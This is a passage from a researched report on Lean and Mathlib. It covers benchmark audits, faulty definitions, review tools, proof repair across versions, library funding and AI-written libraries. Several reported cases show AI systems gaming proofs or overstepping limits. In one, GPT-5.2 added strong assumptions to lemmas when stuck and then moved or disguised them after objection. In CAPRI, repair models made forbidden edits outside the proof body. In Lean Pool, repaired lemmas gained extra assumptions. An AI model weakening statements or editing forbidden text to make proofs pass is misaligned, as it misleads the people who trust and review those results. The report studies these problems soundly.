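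The 291 cases include only faults that somebody found and fixed, so they don't give an error rate. Counts of the fixes also differ. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports 511 merged fixes in the same collection by 2 October 2026. An audit of 100 non-open statements from the collection's first tagged release is more informative. It found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. *Formal Conjectures* treats 14 percent as a lower bound on the error rate.

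### Two audits of benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F. They distinguish unfaithful statements from loopholes in scoring and from decay as Lean and Mathlib change. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample. These totals cover 13 released versions of the benchmarks, many of them copies of one another, so one fault may count several times. More than half of the certified faults (208) are in ProverBench, and nearly all of those seem to concern its use of axioms.

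Many of the warnings arise because Lean gives every arithmetic expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. Possible division by zero caused 1,518 warnings and natural-number subtraction caused 796. Most of these are only suspicions, since the statement may rule out the bad case in a way the checker can't recognise.

Truncated subtraction made the clearance theorem trivially true, but it can also make a true statement false. One benchmark problem is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. This is true because b = a + 2 always works. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the second form never equals 2. Since 1² + 1 = 2, the formal statement is false.

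In another case, a hypothesis stated that an infinite word has no period shorter than N, but it counted zero as a period. Every word repeats after zero steps, so no word satisfies the hypothesis, and a prover can derive any conclusion from it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Unprovable statements in a benchmark can therefore make a prover look weaker than it is, while statements that are too easy make it look stronger.

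Program specifications fared worse in an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave each task's plain description to three coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's. An agent that concluded the benchmark's specification was wrong had to give an argument or a counterexample.

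Claude found fault with 80 of the 161 reference specifications in at least one of its runs. A single flag from a language model is weak evidence, so Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's outputs themselves and compared its verdicts with those of the other two agents, which hadn't contributed to the count. At least one of those two agents faulted the reference on 77 of 81 flawed tasks (the 80 plus one with a faulty helper definition). The CLEVER team then reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them. This is the most persuasive confirmation, because the team had the most reason to defend its specifications.

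In 48 of the 80 specifications, the fault was a common mistake in writing Lean. The most frequent mistake, with 15 cases, was writing "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For example, no program can meet the specification "the list is nonempty and the result is its largest element", because the specification is false for an empty list whatever the program returns.

These audits show how often people and models write statements that don't match the intended meaning, but not how many wrong definitions survive in a shared library, where more users could notice a mistake.

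### Wrong definitions inside Mathlib

Mathlib's contributors have found some wrong definitions in the library. In topology, a residual set is large in a particular sense. The standard definition starts from countable intersections of dense open sets, but Mathlib's started from countable intersections of open sets where the intersection itself is dense. The two agree in Baire spaces, which include most spaces analysts use, but not necessarily elsewhere. Weilacher (2022) pointed this out in December, in *Wrong definition of residual?*. He found no place where Mathlib used its definition outside Baire spaces. Yury Kudryashov, who had written it, replied that he hadn't cared about other spaces. Weilacher's correction was still under review the following May.

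Mathlib's definition of an ordered monoid also had an extra condition, that b < c whenever a + b < a + c. The message for mathlib's commit *feat(algebra/ordered_monoid): correct definition* dates this condition to "ancient times" and gives no source for it. The condition is harmless for the integers or the real numbers, where it follows from the standard definition, but it excludes the subsets of a set, with union as the operation and inclusion as the order. If a and b are both {1} and c is {2}, then a ∪ b is strictly inside a ∪ c, although b is not inside c. Mathlib's theorems about ordered monoids were true, but nobody could apply them to these subsets.

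A third definition, which underlies Mathlib's theory of smooth manifolds, is too general. Mathlib's contributors discussed it in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. The definition allows a smooth manifold to have a fractal boundary, and it doesn't guarantee that every complex manifold is also a real one. One participant called it wrong, while others saw some value in its generality. They debated the alternatives for at least two months, and one complained that the delay was blocking work on Riemannian manifolds, which have a notion of distance.

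Nobody in these three discussions reported a theorem that turned out to be empty. The first fault lay outside the cases people used, the second made theorems apply too narrowly, and the third made some expected results impossible to prove. This is mildly reassuring about Mathlib, but three known faults are little evidence about faults nobody has noticed. Specifications in other shared libraries have had cruder mistakes, such as Cryspen's definition of multiplication as squaring.

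### Does reuse expose the faults?

Defenders of shared libraries can reply that heavy use tests a definition. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) explains that authors often settle on a definition by trial and error, formalizing standard theorems about it and discarding versions that prove unwieldy. Later users continue the process, and when one finds a mistake, a single correction can reach everybody. If 20 projects each had their own definition of clearance, somebody would have to find and fix the same mistake 20 times.

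How well this works depends on how people use the definition. `Safe` is too weak, so anyone who has to prove a robot safe succeeds at once and has little reason to look further. Someone who assumes `Safe` and tries to prove that the robot never touches anybody gets stuck, because `Safe` implies nothing about distance. The definition of odd coefficients is too strong. Anyone who assumes it can prove anything, and only someone who tries to prove that x + 1 has the property will run into trouble.

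Reuse is a good test of a definition when some users prove that things satisfy it and others draw consequences from it. Mathematicians regularly do both, and they know hundreds of facts that should hold under a correct definition of a manifold. But once engineers prove that their system meets a safety specification, people usually rely on the result without proving anything further from it. There are also few established theorems against which to check a definition of clearance. Reuse is therefore a much weaker test for new safety concepts than for standard mathematics.

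CLEVER provides some evidence for this. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude verified a program against each of 34 of them, and an engineer who saw only those proofs would have had no warning that the specifications were wrong.

### Checks before anyone relies on a definition

Library authors can supply the missing kind of use by proving sanity lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. Paulson (2025) warns in *The concept of definition* that a proof that all widgets are stable isn't worth much if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable. This suggests proving that at least one thing satisfies the definition and at least one does not. For `Safe`, the second proof would fail because every robot satisfies the definition. A lemma that clearance plus radius equals distance would also fail, because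 0 + 40 is not 30.

*Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to prove such lemmas for every new definition. It contains 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop basic facts about definitions, which together make up 36 percent of the collection. Its maintainers also regularly run automated provers to try to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect any surprising success. Weaker provers suit this work well, because an unexpectedly easy proof is the kind of warning sign that was missing for the clearance theorem.

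A second defence is to write another definition independently and prove that the two agree. For example, ProofNet's original version describes a perfect set through its cluster points, and a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would treat these as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. With that proof, a mistake would go unnoticed only if it affected both definitions.

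A proof that two definitions are equivalent can be misleading when they share a dependency. In one CLEVER task, an agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference only because both used the same faulty helper definition. CLEVER's equivalence test also accepts any two specifications that no program can meet, since both are false of every program. Failure to prove equivalence does not necessarily mean that either specification is wrong. In 13 tasks with sound references, the agents' specifications followed a different but defensible reading of the description.

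Independent review can catch faults that no proof will reveal, but even careful reviewers miss many of them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of 50 theorem statements that had been formalized by hand and already reviewed. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

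AI review also needs people to sort through its findings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems chosen because they had labels for known faults. It detected 91 percent of the faults, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct. Later models may do better, but even a reviewer that rejects too much can be useful for a definition that thousands of theorems will depend on, because checking a false alarm takes just one more reading.

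### Keeping a review valid

Suppose a reviewer approves a theorem, and someone later edits a definition that the theorem depends on indirectly. The theorem's text is unchanged and its proof may still pass, but the reviewer approved the old meaning.

ProofPatch is designed for this problem. Lean expands every statement into a complete form, with notation and hidden arguments written out, before the kernel checks it. ProofPatch computes a fingerprint of that form, a short code that changes if the content changes. It then combines the fingerprints of everything the statement depends on:

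R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)})

F(d) is the fingerprint of item d itself, D(d) is the set of the project's own items that its statement (or, for a definition, its body) refers to, and H is a hash function, which condenses its inputs into one code. If somebody changes `clearance` to use integers, its fingerprint changes, and so does R for `Safe` and for every theorem that mentions `Safe`. If the kernel can confirm by computation that the old and new forms are equal, the approvals of those theorems stay valid. Otherwise, ProofPatch sends them back to the reviewers.

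Che and colleagues illustrate this with a function that restricts x to the range from lo to hi. They change its definition from max(lo, min(hi, x)) to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two agree unless lo is greater than hi. With lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the old version gives 5 and the new one gives 0. Every proof in the file still passes after the change, but ProofPatch sends back six of the seven approvals, including those of two theorems that never mention the function by name. Reviewers can also lock a definition, and ProofPatch then blocks any edit that changes it, whether by a person or an AI agent.

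To test ProofPatch, Che and colleagues took 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files and treated every theorem in the earlier version as approved. The tool sent back 118 of the 12,898 approvals. Comparing only the text of each statement missed 78 of these, and a more careful text comparison missed one but sent back 1,831 approvals. ProofPatch missed none, which is less impressive than it sounds because the test used the tool's own criterion to decide which approvals were outdated. The tool is also cautious enough to send back approvals unnecessarily. After one edit to a setting above a definition, it sent back the approvals of 26 theorems that all stated the same facts as before.

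ProofPatch can also help with the original approval. It removes each hypothesis in turn to test whether the theorem still holds, and it searches for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. On the clearance theorem, it would find that the robot's starting position makes no difference to its safety, which should make any reviewer suspicious. But these checks caught only 8 percent of the unfaithful statements in a set of 1,527 with known labels. They flagged 85 statements and were right about 75. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and finding those requires comparing the formal statement with what its author meant.

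All approvals also expire when a project moves to a new version of Lean or Mathlib, because ProofPatch tracks definitions outside the project only by name and version. Mathlib has a release every month, so a project that keeps up with it would have to repeat its reviews monthly.

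## Proof repair and upkeep

Those monthly releases can also break existing proofs, which is a more basic problem than expired reviews. A proof script relies on lemma names, the form of definitions and the behaviour of tactics, and any of these may change from one version of a library to the next.

### Why correct proofs stop checking

Baanen and colleagues report that the vast majority of fixes for breakages in Mathlib deal with a renamed lemma or definition, a renamed file, or a superficial change of syntax.

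Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, checked three releases of the Archive of Formal Proofs, nearly 11 million lines in total, with later versions of Isabelle. Whenever a proof step failed, their program assumed the current goal and continued, so that an early failure wouldn't hide later ones. They found 12,079 failures, roughly one for every 900 lines.

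Improvements caused some of these failures. Isabelle2021-1 added rules that let the simplifier replace max(a, b) with the larger number whenever it can tell which one is larger. When the `auto` tactic applied these rules in an older proof about a sequence, it took a different path and got stuck, because simplification doesn't backtrack. With thousands of rules in use, finding the one responsible can take a long time.

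A small invented example in Lean shows the same mechanism:

```lean
def twice (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem twice_add_zero (a b : Nat) (h : twice a = b) :
    twice (a + 0) = b := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

Here `simp` turns a + 0 into a, which leaves the goal `twice a = b`. Then `rw [h]` replaces `twice a` with b, and Lean accepts b = b. Now suppose somebody adds a true and useful lemma to the library:

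```lean
@[simp] theorem twice_eq (n : Nat) : twice n = 2 * n := by
  unfold twice
  omega
```

The tag makes `simp` use the lemma everywhere, so in the first proof `simp` now goes one step further and leaves `2 * a = b`. `rw [h]` then fails because the goal no longer contains `twice a`. One repair is to replace both lines of the proof with `simpa using h`, which simplifies the goal and the hypothesis in the same way and then compares them, so it works with or without the new lemma. Another repair is to replace `simp` with `simp only [Nat.add_zero]`, which restricts the tactic to that one lemma.

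Users can also disable a rule that causes trouble. Makarius (2025), in *Simplifier fails when dealing with mix of Pure and HOL terms*, traced a broken Isabelle example to a change made more than five years earlier, in July 2020. According to the release notes, the simplifier would now substitute more aggressively, and users could disable the new behaviour inside any proof that broke.

Changing a definition can do more harm. If someone changed `twice` to round its result up to a multiple of four, `twice_add_zero` would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how `twice` works. But `twice_eq` would be false, so no change to its proof could repair it.

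### How Mathlib limits the damage

When Mathlib's contributors rename a lemma, they keep the old name for several months, with a marker that links it to the new one. A proof that uses the old name still checks, and Lean shows a warning that gives the replacement. These warnings don't work for renamed files, because Lean loads imports before it can issue them. So contributors leave a file under the old name that other projects can still import, and a linter suggests what to import instead.

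This wouldn't have helped with `twice_add_zero`, where every name stayed the same. Mathlib relies on linters to prevent failures of that kind. It defines 26 syntax linters, which inspect each command as Lean processes it, and gets 10 more from its dependencies. Another 17 linters, called environment linters, run once over all the finished declarations. They suit checks that need the whole library, such as whether lemmas tagged for `simp` are in normal form.

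Baanen and colleagues call `simp` and `aesop` flexible tactics because they accept many kinds of goal and leave varied results. `rw` is rigid because it does one specific thing and may fail if the goal changes slightly. One syntax linter forbids a rigid tactic from acting on a goal or hypothesis that a flexible one has just changed, and the `twice` proof breaks this rule. The rule makes an exception for tactics such as `ring`, whose output is more predictable. `simpa using h` obeys the rule because no rigid tactic follows it.

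Another linter warns when a tactic leaves several goals and the script doesn't handle them in separate blocks. If a proof divided into blocks breaks later, the failure stays in one block and is easier to find. Projects outside Mathlib can use all of these linters.

### Repairs for a script and repairs for a prover

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs about small Lean programs survive changes that preserve the programs' behaviour. They made 458 variants, had Lean prove that each one always returns the same result as the original, and rechecked the old proofs against the variants without editing them. Giving a program's result a temporary name broke none of the proofs. Moving the program's body into a helper function broke 98 percent of the human-written proofs and 75 to 90 percent of the proofs by three specialised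 provers.

Nearly all the human-written proofs start by unfolding the program's definition. After the code is moved into a helper, this step exposes only a call to the helper, and the proof has no step that unfolds it. Such a break takes little thought to fix, though it looks severe. For these structural failures, predefined edits of a single identifier, made without a model, repaired 51 of 54 eligible human-written proofs and 58 of 85 eligible model-written ones. However, the programs are very short, and the human-written proofs mostly concern one-line programs.

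Small models can learn repairs that take somewhat more judgement. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, took 39,492 correct proofs and made about 260,000 broken versions. They replaced a lemma with a similar one, swapped a tactic for a related one, or had a language model rewrite one or more lines and kept the results that failed. They trained models on these errors and tested them on 1,835 broken proofs of other theorems. Each model saw Lean's error message and had one attempt:

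| Model | All errors | Wrong tactic | Wrong lemma | One bad line | Several bad lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on repairs | 27.4% | 39.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 19.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, trained on repairs | 34.6% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 26.8% | 34.2% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 32.6% |

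The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. With training, the 4-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one eight times its size. But the 8-billion-parameter prover's gains came entirely from fixing wrong tactics and wrong lemmas, the errors most like a rename. Training made almost no difference to how well it repaired rewritten lines, where part of the argument is missing, and the larger model stayed well ahead on these.

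These errors are also artificial. A correct proof always existed close to the broken one, whereas an upgrade may remove a lemma and leave nothing similar in its place.

In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested repairs closer to writing a new proof. They removed proof steps from multithreaded Rust programs and gave coding agents 20 minutes to restore them. Four agents using GPT-5.6 Luna each filled between 56 and 64 of 75 individual gaps. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing, the agents each completed only five to eight of 17 modules.

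Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one, but independent failures alone could explain the figures. The modules have about four gaps each, and four independent 80 percent chances of success give a 41 percent chance that all four succeed, as in the premise-selection example, which is within the observed range of 29 to 47 percent. Upgrades have the same problem, since a project compiles only when every broken proof in it works again.

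Claude Sonnet 4.6 later filled five of the seven gaps that no agent had filled, but completed only one of the seven modules still unsolved. Trying a second model only on the first one's failures can therefore help, but it doesn't show which of the two is stronger.

A false assumption is harder to repair than a missing step. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a case in a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that another program no longer needs. The original proof didn't cover data that a program can update after creating it. Such updates can make an older object point to a younger one, which violated the collector's invariant. People began strengthening the code, the specification and the proof, and OpenAI's Codex then helped repair the rest. The final theorem stayed the same, but its proof needed a new invariant. This is one case with a strong assistant,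 so it doesn't show what a cheaper model could have done.

When repairing a proof, models may also change text they were supposed to leave alone. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) ran five repair methods on 12 failed Isabelle proofs, three times each. Isabelle accepted 144 of the 180 results, but six of those contained forbidden changes. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and made no forbidden changes, compared with 31 valid repairs when it could edit the whole file. The restriction reduced the number of valid repairs only slightly, and it matters more for a model that nobody supervises closely.

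In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), the same researchers audited a larger project about the controller for a pair of tanks. Sixteen of its 100 original declarations had changed materially. The main theorem had come to assume three of the four requirements it was meant to prove.

### A library newer than the model

Outdated names are a problem when models repair proofs, as well as when they write them. Lu and colleagues found in *Lean Refactor* that the training data of every recent frontier model they examined ended before Mathlib's recent releases. Mathlib's deprecation warnings can give such a model a lemma's new name, but only for several months after the renaming.

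They also measured how quickly machine-written proofs go out of date. All 194 of their competition proofs worked in Lean 4.19. Without any edits, 187 still worked in version 4.22, 141 in version 4.26 and 140 in version 4.29. At one version a month, more than a quarter had stopped working within ten months. After Lu and colleagues' system shortened the proofs, 166 still worked in version 4.29. Shortening did not help on their other set of competition problems, where the original proofs lasted longer.

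A small model can get some of the missing knowledge from outside. Lu and colleagues built a database of 9,237 strategies for rewriting proofs and recorded which versions of Lean many of them work in. They then tested GPT-OSS-20B on three versions of Lean released after its training data ended. The task was to shorten proofs:

| Lean version | No strategies | All strategies | Only strategies that work in this version |
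|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 27.6% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| 4.16 | 27.1% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| 4.14 | 29.4% | 29.1% | 27.6% |

Filtering strategies by version, rather than offering all of them, increased the average reduction in length by 2.5 percentage points for version 4.22 and 0.6 for version 4.16. For version 4.14, where fewer strategies were compatible, it made the reduction 1.6 points smaller. These effects are small and come from a different task, so they are only weak evidence that version labels would help a small model with repairs.

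### Lean Pool

The largest record of AI upkeep comes from Lean Pool, an archive of finished Lean projects that AI agents import, update and shorten. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, reports that on 21 September the archive held 211 projects and 3.2 million lines, more than Mathlib. People wrote 70, AI wrote 102, and the other 39 are mixed. One project, on the equations of fluid flow, accounts for a fifth of the lines. Ilin runs the archive, and AI wrote nearly all of the paper, so the figures need independent confirmation.

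When a new version of Lean appears, a program rebuilds every project, assigns each one that fails to a repair agent, and combines the agents' changes. The archive has completed six upgrades:

| New Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that broke | Lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 25,583 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 5,653 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 5,221 |
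| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 5,951 |

In the last upgrade, 95 of the 97 repair jobs succeeded. That figure slightly overstates the agents' success, because a successful job's changes could still conflict with those from other jobs. Further work with agents fixed the remaining errors and adapted shared code to changes in Mathlib. Some supporting lemmas also gained extra assumptions, so the successful build doesn't show that every statement is as strong as before.

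Maintainers oversee what enters the archive, and contributors can correct their own projects. Ilin did not log how many hours people spent on upgrades or what the agents cost. Lean Pool shows that AI agents can do most of the repair work on a large archive, but it does not show that weaker models can, because the records do not establish which model made each past repair.

The only prices available are for reviews of new material. An early review service produced 285 reports at a median estimated price of 20 cents. A later one, since switched off, split up large submissions to read them in full and produced six reports at a median price of $89, at standard rates.

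### Does reuse save more than upkeep costs?

Without figures for cost or hours, the number of changed lines is the best available measure of Lean Pool's upkeep, though a rough one. The upgrade to 4.34.0-rc1 changed 4,676 lines although only three projects had broken, so much of the total must be tidying.

The six upgrades changed 58,774 lines. An average project in the archive has about 15,300 lines, so the changes amount to about four projects' worth of text, or about two if most edits replaced one line with another, which counts as two changed lines. If editing a line takes as much work as writing one, premise 5 holds only if reuse has saved people at least that much writing.

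Ilin lists five later developments that reused results from the archive, two of them his own. Most reused a single theorem or a few files. But reusing one theorem can save thousands of lines of proof, so even five cases might justify the effort. He also cites an audit of solutions to the lean-eval benchmark, in which more solutions shared code with Lean Pool than with any other outside repository. However, the audit counts copied code, which doesn't benefit from the archive's later upkeep. The premise is plausible for Lean Pool, but these records aren't enough to confirm it.

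Mathlib is reused far more, so the work of maintaining it is spread over more proofs. But one change to a popular lemma can break proofs in every project that uses it, and the repairs grow with the number of users. Each project therefore has to save more work by using Mathlib than it takes to keep up with its changes. In the break-even formula, these later repairs belong in c₁, the effort of a proof with the library, as well as in the library's own upkeep.

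A project can avoid these repairs by keeping the software versions it started with. Its proofs remain valid, and anyone can recheck them with the old software. But a project that depends on Mathlib must use the same version of Lean as Mathlib, so it can't use new Mathlib lemmas without upgrading both. Freezing the versions therefore suits a finished proof about a system that won't change, but a library that others want to combine with current work has to be upgraded regularly.

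## Who pays for shared formal libraries and who reviews them

Mathlib is a public good in the economic sense, because its open licence lets anyone copy it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Public goods tend to be underfunded, since people benefit whether or not they contribute. A project that upgrades to a new version of Mathlib, for example, has to repair its own proofs but pays nothing toward the work on Mathlib itself.

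The invented library from the break-even example takes 1,000 hours to build and saves eight hours per proof. If 50 teams each plan ten proofs, it would save each team 80 hours, or 4,000 hours in total. A team that built it alone would spend 1,000 hours to save 80, but if all 50 teams contributed 20 hours, each would come out 60 hours ahead. A team that left the work to the others would gain the full 80 hours, and if every team reasons that way, nobody builds the library.

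Leaving upkeep aside, a company that expects to write more than 125 such proofs would gain even if it built the whole library itself. Large users therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a library, but they don't need to share it.

Unlike a lemma, which can be reused indefinitely, an hour of a reviewer's time can be spent only once. Agreement on definitions is also hard to reach, as Mathlib's long debate over manifolds showed. Cheaper AI proofs don't settle such debates, and they give reviewers more contributions to check.

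### Who funds the work

Most of the published money for Lean has come from a few wealthy donors. The Simons Foundation gives the amounts for the first two gifts below, and Lean FRO lists the others in its own history:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University, for a centre focused on Lean | $20 million |
| 2023 | Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5 million |
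| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib Initiative | $5 million |
| February 2026 | Harmonic | Lean FRO | – |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | – |

Lean FRO doesn't say how much Amazon and Harmonic gave, but it calls Amazon's donation the largest in its history, which presumably means more than $5 million. Amazon also employs de Moura, who leads the organisation. Harmonic built its Aristotle prover on Lean, so both companies are large users that can gain by paying.

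Mathlib receives some public money through research grants. Baanen and colleagues say the US National Science Foundation and its German counterpart, the DFG, supported their work on maintaining the library. In Britain, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supports a different kind of shared resource, its platform for world models.

Funding for new results is far larger than these gifts. The start-up Axiom Math raised $200 million in March 2026, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. That is 20 times what Gerko gave to Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative together. Investors expect a return, and a company can sell access to a prover more easily than the upkeep of a free library.

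When Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4, contributors translated about a million lines in ten months and, to save time, left well over 5,000 notes where the translation needed a workaround. Baanen, Morrison and Commelin dealt with over two-thirds of the notes in early 2025, and about 1,500 remained that August. Baanen and Commelin both list Lean FRO as an affiliation. Clearing these notes is upkeep that proves no new theorems, so it might well have taken much longer without paid staff.

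Gifts also run out, but the libraries still need upkeep. Lean FRO began in July 2023 with a planned life of five years, after which it is supposed to become a foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. That foundation will need a regular income.

### Mathlib's queue

Every change to Mathlib needs human approval. Anyone may comment on a contribution, and reviewers, who have a record of useful reviews, can recommend it to the roughly 30 maintainers. A maintainer then decides whether to approve it, and a bot merges the change if it passes the automatic tests. Reviewers had recommended about one in three of the contributions merged in the year to August 2025. Most maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties.

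Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers concentrate on things like whether a definition suits later work and whether a lemma is in the right place. They also teach newcomers how to write for the library. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* recommends discussing a contribution before and while working on it, and says that small fixes and single lemmas in existing theories are almost always welcome.

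In August 2025, Mathlib had about 1,500 open contributions, or 50 per maintainer, and the number was rising steadily. Some were waiting for their authors or for another change, not for a reviewer. But that month, a list of neglected contributions included a reorganisation of part of topology that had spent 75 days in review with nobody assigned to it.

The blogger thequantummilkman writes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that AI tools contribute to this growth, but found no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. The potential volume is very large. According to a Mathlib maintainer quoted on skybrian-links, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had the company's Sol model formalize a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The model wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, and Alexeev made them public in June 2026. Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines,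 so at that average rate it would need nearly five years to add as much code.

Ilin says Mathlib grows only linearly because of strict human review. Review time probably limits growth, but the number of maintainers has been rising too. If growth is still linear, other factors may also matter, such as the work of fitting new material into an ever larger library.

### A library that is merely true

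In late 2025, Morrison and Commelin drafted a proposal to divert AI-written mathematics from that queue to a separate library called merely-true, which would require only that Lean accept the proofs. Any person, laboratory or company could contribute from an account with an identifiable owner. Software would check that each contribution compiled without placeholders or added axioms, then merge it without human review. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work.

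Morrison and Commelin hoped that several groups running AI provers would contribute, and that the library would provide shared training data and perhaps material for human mathematicians. thequantummilkman supports leaving the library unreviewed, because any hours spent reviewing it would be taken from curated libraries such as Mathlib.

The blogger objects to the upgrade rule, under which maintainers would delete every file that stopped compiling and rely on AI agents to repair and restore it. This appears to be a serious problem, since Lean Pool recorded a single upgrade that broke about half of its projects. Deleting a file would also break every file that imports it. The blogger would rather keep the statements and mark their broken proofs with `sorry`.

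In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in February what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained an unpolished extension of Mathlib. His project on Fermat's Last Theorem needed a lot of material about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He also argued that AI couldn't work on problems in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory, because nobody could yet state them in Lean. Such a library might supply the missing definitions sooner.

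The replies raised several difficulties:

- **Size.** Joseph Myers suspected that AI-written proofs would be ten times too long at every level, because models would duplicate lemmas as well as write long proofs. For a result with n levels beneath it, the excess would be a factor of 10ⁿ, or 1,000 for just three levels.
- **Definitions.** Buzzard thought people could check the important ones without much effort. Chris Henson disagreed, because he spends a lot of time checking any definition that AI helped to write.
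- **Changed assumptions.** Shreyas Srinivas had tried to formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing with GPT-5.2. The model wrote reasonable definitions at first, but when it got stuck it added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. After he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions.
- **Harm to Mathlib.** Chris Birkbeck worried that people would stop polishing results for Mathlib once a rough version existed, partly because they would get little credit for the work.

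Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could build much on interfaces it had designed itself. Alexeev's project has since weakened that objection, because its final result depends on hard number theory theorems that Mathlib lacked and that the project's own code proves. But it was a single project with one goal. Definitions also remain a problem, because if nobody reviews a library, nothing prevents it from including a definition like `Safe`, under which every robot counts as safe.

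An untidy library may also do little for weaker provers. DreamProver's library did not help when similar theorems were left ungrouped as it grew. A strong agent can search through duplicates and adapt what it finds, while a weaker one may need somebody to tidy the library first.

Morrison replied to Buzzard that merely-true had never launched, but a library called LeanFrontier now uses a similar rule. It adds any submission that comes from an approved author and passes its software checks, without anyone reading the mathematics.

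### Tau Ceti and Palomar

Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative have since backed a more controlled experiment. Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is a single library that builds on Mathlib and contains only AI-written code. People decide what it should contain by writing and reviewing roadmaps, which are plans for formalizing whole areas of mathematics. AI agents write the code, and other AI agents use rubrics written by people to check it for misformalizations, vacuous statements, and duplication of existing material.

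Each contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, so a project the size of Alexeev's would need at least 400 contributions. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but won't submit its own material to Mathlib, so AI-written code enters Mathlib's queue only if a person chooses to put it there. Mathlib's contributors can adopt and improve whatever they want.

Tau Ceti's founders acknowledge that definitions written by AI are untrustworthy at first. They hope to build trust in these definitions by using them to prove many more theorems and connecting them to other areas. Like reuse in general, this tests standard mathematics better than it tests new safety concepts. In response to Birkbeck's worry, they argue that a correct but rough version needn't discourage anyone from making a better one. They will still delete material that gets in the way of a student's project.

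AI review costs money too. Contributors pay to generate their own code, while Tau Ceti pays for initial reviews for individuals, although its founders write that "we don't really have a budget even for this". Automatic reviews were switched off in early December 2026, and people were starting reviews by hand, some using their own AI subscriptions. The founders want the largest contributors, who put the most strain on the review system, to eventually provide the money or computation for everyone's reviews.

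The Palomar registry deals with the smaller problem of telling whether a project proves what its authors claim. Terence Tao, one of its scientific advisers, explains in the What's new post *Palomar* that even this is hard for non-experts in Lean. They have to rule out cheating, such as added axioms, and check that the formal statement matches the description in words.

Authors therefore submit the statement for readers to inspect in a short file, separate from the proof, and software checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The statement can use definitions only from Lean, Mathlib, Tau Ceti or CSLib. Palomar prominently flags any use of the last two because readers then have more to trust. The proof can rely on any other code, as long as the authors pin it to a specific version.

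| Library or registry | Who writes the code | What a contribution needs | Who reviews it | What happens when Lean changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Mostly people | Valid proofs and good design | People | Contributors repair it |
| merely-true (proposed) | Mostly AI | Valid proofs | Nobody | Broken files disappear until somebody restores them |
| Tau Ceti | AI | Valid proofs that fit a roadmap | AI, using human-written rubrics | AI agents repair it |
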